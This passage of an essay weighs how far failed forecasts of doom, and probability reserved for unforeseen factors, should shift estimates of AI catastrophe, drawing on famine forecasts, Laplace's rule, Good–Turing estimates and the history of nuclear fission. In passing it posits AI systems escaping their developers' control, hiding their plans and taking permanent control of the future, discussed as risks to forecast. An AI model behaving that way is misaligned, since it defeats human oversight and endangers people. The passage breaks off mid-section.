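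The blogger titotal, who wrote *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, objected in the comments that these examples were hand-picked too, and added that people had predicted the Rapture dozens of times and been wrong every time. Titotal wrote that sceptics claim only that people are biased towards expecting apocalypse, not that new things never do harm, and that refuting the claim of bias would take an unbiased set of cases.

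Another problem with the essay is how it scores the forecasts. Some people feared that coffee houses would destroy society, and algon33 gives them credit because some revolutionaries drank coffee. By that standard Ehrlich was also right, since there were some famines in the 1970s. Scoring failures strictly and successes generously, or the reverse, can produce almost any result.

The closest thing to an unbiased count of false alarms comes from public health. In *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), Hansen and Tickner collected 88 cases that critics of regulation had described as false alarms and checked each against the scientific literature. About a third turned out to be real risks, and the evidence on another third was still unsettled. Only four were regulatory false positives, meaning that a government had acted and scientists later had high confidence that the danger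 did not exist.

However, four out of 88 is not the rate at which warnings fail. Hansen and Tickner counted only health and environmental warnings that a government had acted on. This excluded the claim that the measles-mumps-rubella vaccine causes autism, which most people would call a false alarm. Cox (2007), in *Regulatory False Positives*, criticised an earlier publication of the same 88 cases for labelling uncertain risks as real on poor grounds, such as treating a regulator's deliberately cautious upper estimate as the true value. Still, the count shows that a list of alleged false alarms can contain many real dangers, even if a fair number of the third labelled "real" were not.

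Landau-Taylor's list has a similar weakness. It includes nuclear war, but no large nuclear war has happened, so forecasts of what one would do to civilisation are untested rather than failed. It also includes global warming, which is still under way.

### Which past cases to compare with

Even a complete record of past forecasts would not settle which cases to count. A forecast of AI catastrophe could be counted among forecasts of mass death, forecasts of extinction, claims about new technologies, or claims about what happens when something more capable than humans arrives, and these classes give very different frequencies.

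| Comparison class | What the record shows | Chance it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts of mass death | Warnings of a second world war and of a global pandemic came true; forecasts of mass famine in the 1970s did not | Well above zero, though there is no full count |
| Forecasts of human extinction | None has come true | Close to zero |
| New technologies | Thousands have arrived and none has ended humanity | Far below 1% |
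| Arrival of a more capable species | Every other human species died out after ours spread; large animals lost under a fifth of their genera in Africa and nearly nine-tenths in Australia | From under 20% to near certainty |

Forecasts in the first class are hard to score. In 1932 the British politician Stanley Baldwin warned that the next war would wipe out European civilisation, chiefly from the air. The war came and cities were bombed, but according to the Palladium essay it killed around 7% of Europe's people, about the same share as the Thirty Years' War, and most of the dead were killed by bullets and shells. Baldwin's forecast could count as a success because a terrible war did come, or as a failure because he was wrong about its scale.

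Catastrophe is very rare among new technologies mostly because the class is full of things that nobody seriously expected to end the world. The investor Sarah Guo said in 2024 that people had once considered everything from trains to electricity the end of the world. Victorian doctors did suspect that the motion of trains drove passengers mad, and New Yorkers in the 1880s rightly feared overhead wires that electrocuted repairmen, but these were fears of local harm. Adding thousands of harmless inventions to the class lowers the frequency of catastrophe but provides no evidence about the few that are dangerous.

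The last class, by contrast, contains frightening cases, but it is unclear how closely they resemble AI. People build AI systems, train them and decide whether to release them, whereas mammoths had no such control over humans. Scientists also dispute how many of the extinctions were due to climate rather than hunting. But humans wiped out many of these animals while pursuing other things, without needing to want them dead, which is close to what AI forecasters fear.

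The philosopher Hans Reichenbach recommended using the narrowest reference class for which there are reliable statistics. This advice gives little help with AI, because the narrowest class, arrivals of AI systems more capable than people, has no members yet, and every wider class includes cases that differ in ways that might matter. The choice of a class can be justified by a reason to think that the feature its members share affects the outcome. The wheat and fertiliser that fed India have no bearing on whether an AI system will obey its makers, so a class defined by the content of the forecasts, such as "predictions of mass death", has little to recommend it.

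The best reason for grouping forecasts of AI catastrophe with failed forecasts of doom is that the forecasters reasoned in similar ways. The Paddocks and Ehrlich, who predicted mass famine, named the remedies but underrated them. AI forecasters who put the chance of catastrophe above 90% also name possible remedies, such as easy alignment or an international ban, and judge each one unlikely. If people systematically underrate remedies, both groups' forecasts would be too pessimistic. But the evidence that people do this is a handful of forecasts that became famous because they failed. A fair test would also have to include people who expected a remedy to arrive in time and were disappointed.

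### Extinctions that nobody could record

Nobody could look back on an extinction forecast that came true, so anyone who examines past extinction forecasts will find only failures. *Don't Be Comforted by Failed Apocalypses* makes this point in reply to people who cite the record of failed prophecies.

The idea comes from *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010), which deals mainly with natural dangers such as asteroids and supervolcanoes. In its simplest example, a giant eruption has a 50% chance of happening during some past period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving it. Out of 100 possible histories, 50 have no eruption and people survive. The other 50 have an eruption, and people survive in only 5. So people are around to look back in 55 histories, and only 5 of those, about 9%, contain an eruption. Someone who estimated the danger from the historical record would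 get 9% when the true figure was 50%. The error grows as the disaster becomes less survivable. Ćirković and colleagues conclude that a frequency taken from history deserves no confidence at all if the event would certainly kill everyone.

Thomas (2024) disputes this in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, arguing that our inability to observe our own extinction does not bias estimates based on the historical record. Suppose 20 forecasts of extinction have failed. If each had a 10% chance of being right, humanity had about a 12% chance of surviving all 20. If each had a one-in-a-thousand chance, humanity had a 98% chance. If survival counts as ordinary evidence, as his side holds, the record favours the lower estimate by about eight to one. If it doesn't count, because any observer was bound to find that humanity had survived, the record favours neither.

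In a well-known example from the philosopher John Leslie, a prisoner faces a firing squad of fifty marksmen, and all of them miss. He could never have observed his own death, but he would still be foolish not to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, humanity's long survival suggests that extinction is rare. This argument is disputed, but for AI the dispute may matter less than it seems, because the record of failed forecasts is weak evidence for choosing between small probabilities. If each of the 20 forecasts had carried a 1% chance of extinction, humanity would still have had an 82% chance of surviving them all, so its survival barely favours a chance of one in a thousand over one in a hundred. Many of the failed forecasts were also religious prophecies with no physical mechanism behind them, so their failure tells us little about a forecast that has one.

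The observation effect removes from the record only forecasts of extinction that came true. If hundreds of millions of people had starved in the 1970s, billions would have survived to see that Ehrlich was right, so his failed forecast of famine is evidence about his methods. The effect also doesn't apply to every kind of AI catastrophe. If AI systems took permanent control of the future but left humans alive, the survivors would know that the forecast had come true. Even when a forecast is of extinction, people can still check its intermediate steps, such as whether AI systems have become more capable or have escaped their developers' control.

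### Warnings that people acted on

Some predicted disasters don't happen because people act on the warnings. Landau-Taylor includes pollution among the apocalypses that never arrived, but he also reports that most wealthy countries required cleaner technology throughout the 1970s and that industry replaced the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. If the danger was real and the response removed it, counting the warning as a failure is misleading.

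Suppose that 40 of 100 warnings concern real dangers. People act in time to prevent 30 of those disasters, and the other 10 happen. The record then contains 10 disasters from 100 warnings. Ignoring every warning would have produced 40 disasters, so the risk of ignoring a warning is 40%, not 10%. The 10% rate depends on people usually responding, so it isn't evidence that responding is unnecessary.

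The same record does give a forecaster who is nearly certain of catastrophe a reason to be less sure, because that forecaster must believe that people won't respond adequately, and people have responded successfully before. So the 10% can be a fair guide to what will happen if people go on responding as they have, while 40% is the fair guide for someone deciding whether to respond. Yudkowsky's statement in Time was about the result of building a superhumanly smart AI, so his forecast wouldn't have failed if governments prevented anyone from building one.

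Forecasters can abuse this defence, since anyone whose predicted disaster never arrives can claim to have prevented it. The best check is what happened where people did little. In 1976 American officials feared a swine flu epidemic and set out to vaccinate the whole country. According to Hansen and Tickner, only 40 million of 200 million Americans received the vaccine, and the epidemic never came. With four-fifths of the population unvaccinated, the vaccine can hardly have stopped it, so the alarm was false.

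The millennium bug is harder to judge. Many computers stored years as two digits and could have mistaken 2000 for 1900, so governments and companies spent enormous sums on repairs. Little went wrong on 1 January 2000, even in countries that had done much less, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. But those countries often relied less on computers or used software that others had already repaired. The danger was real in the systems that programmers fixed, but the predictions of general collapse were probably exaggerated.

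Cases where the response worked support acting on credible warnings, but false alarms also do harm. Hansen and Tickner note that the swine flu programme caused some deaths. Pessimists Archive blames ideas like Ehrlich's for forced sterilisation in India and the one-child policy in China. Whether to act on a warning therefore depends on how likely it is to be true and how much harm the action would do if the warning were false.

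### How far a confident forecast should fall

How much failed forecasts of doom should lower a reader's probability of AI catastrophe depends on why she believes the forecast. Some people give a high number because Yudkowsky or others who have thought hard about AI do. For them, the history is a strong reason to lower it, since confident and well-informed people have persuaded large audiences of disasters that didn't come. They should go back to roughly what they would have thought without the forecasters' confidence. A forecaster's own record would be more informative than Ehrlich's, but here too the examples may be unrepresentative. *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* lists several of his past predictions that look overconfident, but its author calls them "cherry-picked" because he couldn't vouch that they were representative.

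Readers who have checked the routes and probabilities for themselves have less reason to lower their estimate, but they still have some. Ehrlich's readers could follow his arithmetic too, and much of it was correct. Past failed forecasts suggest that false dangers attract persuasive arguments more easily than most people assume. The 92% from five independent routes is odds of about 12 to 1 in favour of catastrophe. If a case this persuasive is twice as likely to arise for a false danger as the reader had supposed, the odds halve to 6 to 1, or about 86%. If it is four times as likely, they fall to 3 to 1, or 75%. A factor between two and four seems defensible on this evidence alone, but choosing within that range is a judgement, because no one has counted the cases that would settle it.

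The probability given to dated forecasts should fall further, because the famine forecasters were most clearly wrong about timing. An undated forecast avoids this correction, but Pessimists Archive fairly complains that no amount of uneventful time would make its author admit a mistake. Yudkowsky generally refuses to give dates, though the newsletter quotes him giving children conceived in 2022 only "a fair chance" of living to see kindergarten, which most of them will start in about 2028.

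The strong argument, that AI catastrophe won't happen because Ehrlich was wrong, would need a far larger correction. Lowering 92% to 10% changes the odds from about 12 to 1 in favour to 9 to 1 against, a more than hundredfold shift. To justify that, persuasive arguments for false dangers would have to be over a hundred times as common as the reader had supposed, and a list of forecasts that people remember because they failed can't show this.

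## How much probability to hold back

The 15% reserve in the example of the five routes was an invented number, and the critics' argument depends on its size. With five independent routes at 40% each and a listed blocker at 20%, the estimate was 74%. A reserve of 5% for an unlisted blocker lowers that only to 70%. Lowering it below 50% requires a reserve of about 32%, and lowering it to 10% requires 86%. These calculations assign the whole reserve to blockers, as the critics do. Statisticians and philosophers have several ways of estimating how much probability to reserve for what a forecaster has left out, and their answers differ widely.

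### The chance that the argument is flawed

A report on some risk gives the chance of disaster on the assumption that its own reasoning is sound. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, showed how a reader can allow for the chance that it isn't. Let X mean that the disaster happens, A that the argument is sound, and ¬A that it is flawed. Then

P(X) = P(A) × P(X|A) + P(¬A) × P(X|¬A)

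Here P(X|A) is the report's figure, the chance of catastrophe if its argument is sound, and P(X|¬A) is the fallback probability, the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. A reader thinks there is one chance in a thousand that the argument is flawed, and one chance in a thousand of catastrophe if it is. Her estimate should be about one in a million, a thousand times the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility that the argument is flawed.

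Ord and colleagues collected evidence on how often scientific arguments fail. Journals retract about 6 per 100,000 biomedical papers, but one statistical model suggests the rate would be between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 if every journal were scrutinized as closely as the leading ones. Many flawed papers are never retracted, so even this range is a lower limit on the share of flawed papers. The evidence also covers arithmetic errors. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong 1% to 2% of the time, and about 11% of the statistical results in a sample of papers from Nature and the British Medical Journal contained errors, mostly in rounding or copying.

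Small error rates add up over a long argument. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider opened in New York State, physicists calculated that the chance of it producing a kind of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. *Probing the Improbable* says the calculation took around 30 steps, so a one-in-10,000 chance of error at each step gives a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere, which is far larger than two in a billion. The argument did contain a flaw. It relied partly on the Earth having survived natural collisions of the same kind, but if the Earth had been destroyed, nobody would have been here to observe it. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had been running for five years. Their corrected figure was lower than the original.

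For the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva, Ord and colleagues worked backwards from how much risk people might accept. Destroying the Earth would kill at least 6.5 billion people, the population at the time. If society would accept 1,000 expected deaths for the sake of the experiment, the chance of disaster must be below about 1.5 in ten million. Even if the safety argument has only one chance in 10,000 of containing a serious flaw, the chance of disaster given a flaw must then be below 0.15%, and the safety report gave no reason to believe that it was. Michelangelo Mangano, one of the physicists who assessed the danger from black holes, once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017). A probability that small can only be conditional on the physics being right.

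Ord and colleagues note that the same reasoning lowers extremely high estimates. However, ordinary error rates barely change an estimate of 92%. If the five-route argument has a 1% chance of being flawed and the fallback probability is 10%, the estimate falls to 91%.

But published error rates are a poor guide to arguments about AI, which consist mostly of assumptions about systems that nobody has built. Lord Kelvin's mistake about the age of the Earth is a closer comparison. He calculated 20 to 40 million years from the planet's temperature and the rate at which it loses heat, without knowing about radioactivity, which supplies additional heat. To cover such cases, Ord and colleagues split the soundness of an argument into three parts:

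P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations are correct)

Suppose a forecaster is 80% confident in her general theory of how advanced AI will behave, 80% confident that her list of routes is right and that they are independent, and 99% confident in her arithmetic. Her argument then has a 63% probability of being sound. With a fallback probability of 10%, her estimate falls from 92% to 62%. With a fallback probability of 50%, it falls to 77%.

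These inputs are guesses, and no survey of retractions can improve them. The formula is a theorem of probability, so it can't be wrong, but the reader has to supply the two numbers that matter most. Ord and colleagues argue that their correction matters even to readers who seriously doubt their method. A reader who is 90% sure that the method is mistaken should still raise an estimate of one in a billion to about one in ten million. The same doubt nearly removes the correction to a high estimate, so the reader would lower 92% only to 89%, instead of 62%.

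P(¬A) also covers much more than unlisted blockers. An argument can fail because the forecaster misjudged a factor she did list, as Ehrlich did when he forecast famine in the 1970s. The reserve is therefore only part of P(¬A), and a critic who counts all of P(¬A) as reserve treats known weaknesses as unforeseen factors.

Having several arguments for a conclusion helps less when they share assumptions. A flaw in one argument matters less if an independent argument supports the same conclusion, and the best safety case for the Large Hadron Collider had this structure. Any black holes it produced should evaporate at once. If they don't, they should be unable to shed their electric charge, which would make them detectable by their effects on stars and planets. If that is also wrong, old dense stars have survived cosmic rays, so such black holes must grow too slowly to matter. Five routes to AI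 catastrophe can resemble this, since a mistake about one leaves the other four. But all five assume, for instance, that somebody builds a system powerful enough to threaten humanity, and a mistake in a shared assumption undermines all of them.

### Laplace's rule and the choice of cases

A forecaster can instead look at how often unlisted factors have undone earlier forecasts. With only a few cases, the raw frequency is a bad estimate, because three failures out of three would imply that the next is certain to fail. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule for such cases in the eighteenth century. If something has happened k times in n trials, the chance that it happens next time is

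(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The rule follows from assuming that the true frequency is fixed but unknown, and that every value between 0 and 1 was equally likely at the start. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) sets out that, on this assumption, an unbroken run of n successes has a probability of 1/(n + 1). A run of n + 1 therefore has a probability of 1/(n + 2). Dividing the second probability by the first gives the chance that a run of n continues, (n + 1)/(n + 2). After three successes in a row, the chance of a fourth is 4/5, leaving 1/5 for a failure.

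None of the three dated famine forecasts, by Crookes, the Paddocks and Ehrlich, failed because of an unlisted factor, so Laplace's rule gives a 20% chance that the next one will fail for that reason. Other ways of choosing and scoring the cases give very different amounts to hold back.

| Cases | Number | Undone by an unlisted factor | Reserve | The 74% estimate becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crookes, the Paddocks, Ehrlich | 3 | 0 | 20% | 59% |
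| The same, with Malthus added | 4 | 1 | 33% | 49% |
| The same four, with every underrated remedy counted as unlisted | 4 | 4 | 83% | 12% |
| The four, scored strictly, with six warnings that came true (an invented number) | 10 | 1 | 17% | 61% |
| Forecasts about AI systems more capable than people | 0 | 0 | 50% | 37% |

Counting one debatable case raises the reserve from 20% to 33%. Counting underrated remedies as unlisted raises it to 83%, though the history is the same. The last row is for the cases most like the one in question. There are none yet, so the rule gives 50%, as it does for anything nobody has tried.

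The starting assumption matters as much as the cases. The *Treatise* also considers someone who starts by giving half her probability to the hypothesis that a run never breaks. After three successes, she gives a 1/25 chance that the next case will break the run, instead of 1/5, so the strict count of famine forecasts would justify a reserve of 4%. Three cases are too few to show which assumption is better. Laplace's rule also treats the cases as a random sample, but people remember these cases because the forecasts failed.

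### How often a new kind of cause turns up

Laplace's rule does not account for how varied the past surprises were. If every failed forecast had the same cause, a forecaster could add it to her list, but if each had a different cause, she should expect the next failure to have a new one too.

Alan Turing found a way to measure this while breaking German codes in the Second World War, and his colleague I. J. Good published it in 1953. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next case is of a kind not yet seen is

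number of kinds seen exactly once / number of cases

Suppose a naturalist has caught 100 butterflies, and eight species appear only once. Each of those eight butterflies belongs to a species not found among the other 99. So the next catch has roughly an 8% chance of bringing a species that the collection lacks.

Historians have no agreed tally of why forecasts of disaster failed, so this example is invented. Of 20 failed forecasts, six failed because of new technology, four because of government action, three because of mistaken data and two because of falling birth rates. The other five failed for reasons that each appear only once: a run of good weather, a mineral discovery, a cheap substitute, a change in diet and the end of a war. The estimated chance that the next failure will have a cause not on this list is therefore 5/20, or 25%.

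The estimate depends heavily on how the historian sorts causes into kinds, which, unlike butterfly species, aren't already defined. If she classes the mineral discovery and the cheap substitute together as "new supplies", only three causes appear once and the estimate drops to 15%. If she splits the six cases of new technology into six different inventions, eleven causes appear once and the estimate rises to 55%.

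The estimate also doesn't quite match the critics' question, because it gives the chance that a failed forecast has a cause new to the historian's record. The forecaster may well have listed that cause, as Crookes listed nitrogen fixation before anyone had used it to prevent a shortage. The tally contains only failures, so if 60% of such forecasts fail, the 25% chance falls to 15% across all forecasts. And a cause that prevented a famine may not be able to block every route to AI catastrophe.

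The method also assumes that each case comes about in a similar way. Schipper (2024), in *Predicting the Unpredictable under Subjective Expected Utility*, examined a family of rules that rest on a related assumption, under which the order in which old and new kinds turn up makes no difference. After T cases that included K different kinds, these rules put the chance of a new kind at

(α × K + θ) / (T + θ)

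The number θ reflects how strongly someone expected novelty at the start, and α how far each past novelty leads her to expect another. The invented tally has 20 cases of nine kinds. Setting θ to 1 and α to 0 gives a rule that goes back to the mathematician Augustus De Morgan, under which the chance that the next case is of a new kind is 1/21, or about 5%. Raising α to 0.5 makes the chance 26%. Schipper treats the two numbers as features of a person's beliefs, which an observer could work out from the bets she accepts. They measure how open she is to surprise, not whether AI justifies that much openness. Forecasts of famine in 1898 and of AI catastrophe today are also hardly repeated draws from one unchanging source.

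### Something not on the list

Philosophers of science met the same problem in judging theories. Bayesians treat beliefs as probabilities and revise them as evidence arrives. To work out how probable a theory is after an experiment, they need to know how probable the result was under every possible theory, including those nobody has thought of. In 1970 the philosopher and physicist Abner Shimony dealt with this by adding a "catch-all" hypothesis, which is true if every listed theory is false. An unlisted blocker plays a similar role in a forecast.

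A catch-all can have a probability, but it has no clear likelihood, meaning the probability of a particular piece of evidence if the catch-all is true. Suppose a forecaster holds back 15% for an unlisted blocker, and then AI systems spend a year repeatedly escaping their developers' control. She thought such a year had a 60% chance if there was no unlisted blocker. If there is one, the chance depends on what it is. If the blocker kept AI systems from planning far ahead, the chance might be 10%, and her reserve should drop to 3%. If it worked through public revulsion at accidents, the chance might be 90%, and her reserve should rise to 21%. These two blockers are only illustrations, since naming a blocker puts it on the list. For a blocker she can't describe, she has no way to choose between 3% and 21%.

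Physicists usually compare named theories with one another, so they don't have to decide how much probability to hold back for unknown ones. According to *A Bayesian Model of Credence in Low Energy Supersymmetry* (2024), ordinary Bayesian data analysis avoids assigning absolute probabilities to individual hypotheses because those probabilities depend on every possible theory that could explain the data. Forecasters of AI catastrophe can't do this, because they want an absolute probability.

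We can sometimes average over unknown explanations. In *Three Problems in Formal Epistemology*, Knab (2018) imagines a coin that is either fair or the product of natural forces deep in the Earth, in which case it could have any bias. The chance of two heads in a row is 1/3 when averaged over all the biases, compared with 1/4 for a fair coin. Two heads are therefore slight evidence that the coin is natural, even though nobody had reason to expect a natural coin to favour heads. This works because we know the possible biases in advance, whereas we don't know the possible blockers.

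Knab's other example is more useful for forecasting. If heart disease were twenty times as common in San Diego as in similar cities, it would be reasonable to believe something there was causing it before anyone knew what. By the same reasoning, a forecaster should hold back more probability when events fit none of the scenarios on her list, though it is unclear how much more.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Beyond Uncertainty*, doubt that the broadest form of the catch-all makes sense, because thinking about "all the other ways the world might be" would require grasping the complete set of possibilities, including those one can't describe. They accept a more modest "subjective catch-all", which stands for the possibilities a person suspects she has left out. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, rejects their objection and argues that learning of a new possibility just means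 dividing an old one more finely. The modest version is enough for a forecaster, because her reserve only has to cover factors that might affect her estimate.

Steele and Stefánsson's main example is a proposal to cool the planet by putting reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, which could have side effects that nobody has imagined. Suppose a policy-maker expects a benefit of 10 units in every case she can describe, holds back 10% of her probability for cases she can't, and still rejects the proposal. The described cases contribute 9 units (90% of 10), so she must expect an average loss of more than 90 units in the others. This calculation shows how worried she is and helps check whether her choices are consistent, but it can't show whether 10% was the right amount to hold back.

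Steele and Stefánsson say people should be more open to surprises in situations that are new or very complex, and in those that resemble situations where they have overlooked something before. They give radical technological change as a prime example. This supports holding back some probability for AI, and more than for a familiar danger such as flooding.

### When someone names a new factor

Ordinary Bayesian updating moves probability among possibilities a person has already considered. According to *What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026), it can't by itself add a new possibility. The study of "awareness growth" concerns how her probabilities should change when she learns of one she hadn't considered.

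The economists Edi Karni and Marie-Louise Vierø proposed the best-known rule in 2013, under the name Reverse Bayesianism. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives it as a formula. If E and F are two events that a person already knew about, and π₀ and π₁ are her probabilities before and after she learns of the new possibility, then

π₁(E) / π₁(F) = π₀(E) / π₀(F)

When someone becomes aware of a new possibility, she should reduce the probabilities of the old ones by the same proportion to make room for it. If she thought E twice as likely as F before, she should still think so afterwards.

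When a forecaster with a reserve assigns probability to a newly identified factor, she should take it from the reserve first. Suppose she holds 15% in reserve and gives a new shared blocker 5%. If the blocker is the kind of factor the reserve was meant to cover, she keeps 10% in reserve and leaves her other probabilities unchanged.

| Outcome | Before | New blocker taken from the reserve | New blocker added, reserve not reduced |
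|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe | 63% | 63% | 60% |
| No blocker, but no route leads to catastrophe | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Listed blocker | 17% | 17% | 16% |
| Newly named blocker | – | 5% | 5% |
| Unlisted blocker | 15% | 10% | 14% |

Finding a new blocker, meaning something that could prevent catastrophe, should lower a forecaster's estimate of catastrophe only if the blocker is more probable than her reserve can cover, because the reserve already allows for blockers she couldn't name. Suppose she has reserved 15%. If she gives the new blocker 25% and still wants 5% for others, she needs 30% in total. Reducing everything else in proportion, as Karni and Vierø recommend, lowers the chance of catastrophe from 63% to 52%.

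Proportional reduction is wrong when the new possibility changes how likely the old ones are relative to each other. Steele and Stefánsson give the example of someone who sees their partner enter a friend's house after claiming to be working late, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. An affair now looks less likely compared with an innocent friendship, a change that Reverse Bayesianism forbids. Steele and Stefánsson conclude in *Beyond Uncertainty* that there is no general rule for which beliefs should stay fixed when someone becomes aware of new possibilities. Halpern and Piermont add in *Dynamic Awareness* (2020) that the mere existence of a new possibility can be informative about others.

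Suppose a forecaster learns of a technique that would reliably reveal whether an AI system is hiding its plans. This makes a rogue AI less likely compared with a terrorist using an obedient one, so she has to change the balance between those routes. A new possibility can also weaken a blocker. If she had assumed that any halt in AI progress would last, and then realises that some halts would end after a few decades, her 20% for a technical halt might fall to 12%, which would raise her 74% estimate to 81%.

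It also matters who names the new factor. *Rationalizable Screening and Disclosure under Unawareness* (2025), a paper on bargaining between parties who know about different possibilities, raises the problem that one party may have strategic reasons for mentioning a new possibility. An AI company that suggests a comforting blocker, or a campaigner who suggests a frightening route, may have chosen it for that effect. The forecaster should still consider the suggestion, but should be slower to conclude from it that her list was badly incomplete.

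### Counting the same factor twice

The last column of the table shows the most common way to count a factor twice. The forecaster adds the newly named blocker but keeps her full reserve for whatever remains unnamed, so her estimate drops three points for a possibility the reserve already covered. If she did the same for ten new blockers at 5% each, her estimate would fall from 63% to 38%. Critics can push a forecaster into this error by naming one blocker after another and insisting each time that there must be more.

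The other numbers may already include a reserve, just as they may already include a listed blocker. If a forecaster lowered a route's probability because "something might turn up", a separate reserve would hold the same probability back again. The record of failed doom forecasts supports a correction that lowers 92% to somewhere between 86% and 75%. That correction already allows for persuasive arguments that turned out to be wrong for any reason, including factors they left out. A reader who makes it and then holds back another 15% because of the same famine forecasts is using the same evidence twice.

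The longer and harder people have searched for missing factors, the less they should expect to find. Under De Morgan's rule (θ = 1, α = 0), for example, the chance that the next case is new is 1/(T + 1), which is 20% after four cases and 5% after nineteen. How much a failed search should lower the reserve depends on how likely the search was to succeed. If it had a 50% chance of finding an unlisted blocker that existed, and found none, a reserve of 15% should fall to about 8%. If it had only a 10% chance, the reserve should fall to about 14%. A search by three people from different fields may therefore justify a larger cut than a search by a hundred people who read the same papers.

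A forecaster who lists a few broad blockers needs to hold back less probability than one who lists many narrow ones, because broad items cover more unforeseen possibilities. "Governments ban AI development", for example, covers even kinds of ban that nobody has thought of. People have spent decades arguing over why AI might not end in catastrophe, and most of their reasons fall under headings like easy alignment or a lasting halt. A list drawn from that debate therefore needs a smaller reserve than one written in an afternoon.

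### Which methods give a usable number

Ord and colleagues' formula gives a usable number when an estimate is so close to 0 or 1 that almost any chance of error is larger than the remaining gap. It gives a good reason to reject a 99.9% chance of AI catastrophe, or a one-in-a-billion chance. At 74% or 92%, it shows how the parts fit together, but the result depends on the guesses put into it. The Good–Turing estimate would need a tally that nobody has made and kinds of cause that historians could agree on. The work on catch-alls and awareness growth gives no starting figure, but it does show the direction of several adjustments. The reserve should grow when events fit nothing on the list, and shrink when someone names a factor it covered or a good search finds no new ones.

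That leaves Laplace's rule, which is crude. Applied to the strict count of dated famine forecasts, it gives 20%, or 4% for someone who initially gives more weight to the hypothesis that unlisted factors never decide the outcome. Adding warnings that came true would lower the 20%, while adding Malthus raises it to a third. A reserve between 5% and 20% seems defensible, nearer 20% for a quick list and nearer 5% for one that many different people have tried to extend. In the example, this lowers 74% to between 59% and 70%.

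Critics who want to hold back half or more of the probability for unforeseen factors have to count every remedy that forecasters listed but underrated as if it had been left off the list. A forecaster who suspects she is underrating the chance that alignment is easy should raise that probability and explain why, so that others can examine the evidence and disagree.

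## Forecasts of safety undone by a danger left out of the model

Critics who hold back probability for unforeseen rescues take their evidence from forecasts of disaster. Ehrlich's forecast for the 1970s was so dire that a surprise could hardly have made the decade worse than he predicted, so nearly all the surprises in that record are good ones. When a forecast predicts safety, a surprise can make the outcome worse than predicted. Four well-known examples concern the nuclear chain reaction, a hydrogen bomb test, the ozone layer and American mortgages. In each case, as with the famine forecasts, the question is whether the forecasters left out the decisive factor or listed it and gave it too little weight.

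### The nuclear chain reaction

Ernest Rutherford had a good reason to dismiss atomic power as "moonshine" in September 1933. Physicists could break up atoms only by firing particles at them, and most of the particles missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. The next day, Leo Szilard thought of a way for the atoms to supply the particles. If an atom that absorbed one neutron split and gave off two, those two could split two more atoms, which would release four neutrons, and so on.

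Until chemists in Berlin split uranium in December 1938, nobody knew of an element that might sustain a nuclear chain reaction. Even then, it was unclear whether uranium released enough neutrons to keep one going. The physicist Isidor Rabi asked Enrico Fermi, the leading expert on neutrons, about the idea, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" According to *When Leo Szilard Saw the Future*, a page from If Anyone Builds It that accompanies a book about the danger of AI, Fermi explained that he meant a remote possibility, which he put at 10%. Rabi replied that 10% is not remote if people may die of it.

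By 1940, some people feared that the uranium samples at Columbia University might blow up New York. J. Harrington tried to reassure them that year in a Scientific American article, "Don't Worry—it Can't Happen", which gave Anders Sandberg's essay *Don't Worry* its title. Harrington described a French experiment on a large mass of uranium under water. Neutrons split some of the atoms, but the new neutrons were moving too fast to split many more, so the reaction died out. The French physicists warned that this might be true only under the conditions of their experiment. Harrington reported the warning and added that most scientists thought the result very likely held in general.

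Whether a chain reaction dies out depends on how many new neutrons each neutron leads to, on average. If a reaction starts with 1,000 neutrons and each leads to 0.9 new ones, fewer than one is left after 66 generations. If each leads to 1.1, there are about 540,000. A modest change in conditions can therefore turn a reaction that dies out into one that grows rapidly, and physicists found two ways to make that change. They could slow the neutrons with a material called a moderator, because slow neutrons are much better at splitting uranium-235, the rare form of uranium in which most of the fission occurs. Fermi himself did this with graphite in Chicago in December 1942. Or they could use nearly pure uranium-235 or the new element plutonium, in which even fast neutrons keep the reaction going, as they did in the bombs of 1945.

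Sandberg concludes from the article that failure under known conditions implies continued failure only if nobody can change those conditions or the result extends smoothly beyond them. Neither was true of uranium. He hears the same argument from people who say that AI systems are too unreliable to improve themselves or carry out harmful plans, and he compares their confidence to a belief that nobody will find an AI version of a moderator or of plutonium. He adds that a proof that AI will always make things up would not show that it is safe, since people also make things up and can clearly cause harm.

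The three denials failed in different ways. Rutherford left out nuclear fission, which nobody had discovered, so his is a true case of an unlisted factor. Fermi listed the chain reaction and gave it a 10% chance, which may have been too low, though its happening once does not prove that. Harrington's case is mixed. Physicists already knew about moderators, including the water in the French experiment, although ordinary water also absorbs too many neutrons. In Britain that spring, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls secretly calculated that a surprisingly small lump of nearly pure uranium-235 would explode, but plutonium was unknown until the following winter. Harrington was also right about the question New Yorkers were asking, because the ordinary uranium at Columbia could not have blown anything up.

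### Castle Bravo

On 1 March 1954 the United States tested a hydrogen bomb, code-named Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *66 years ago* says that the laboratory's scientists predicted a yield of 6 to 7 megatons, while other accounts give figures as low as 5. The bomb produced 15. According to Sonicbomb, a website about nuclear tests, J. Carson Mark, who ran the laboratory's theoretical division, had suspected that the bomb might "go big" and exceed the calculated yield by up to 20%. It exceeded that yield by more than 100%.

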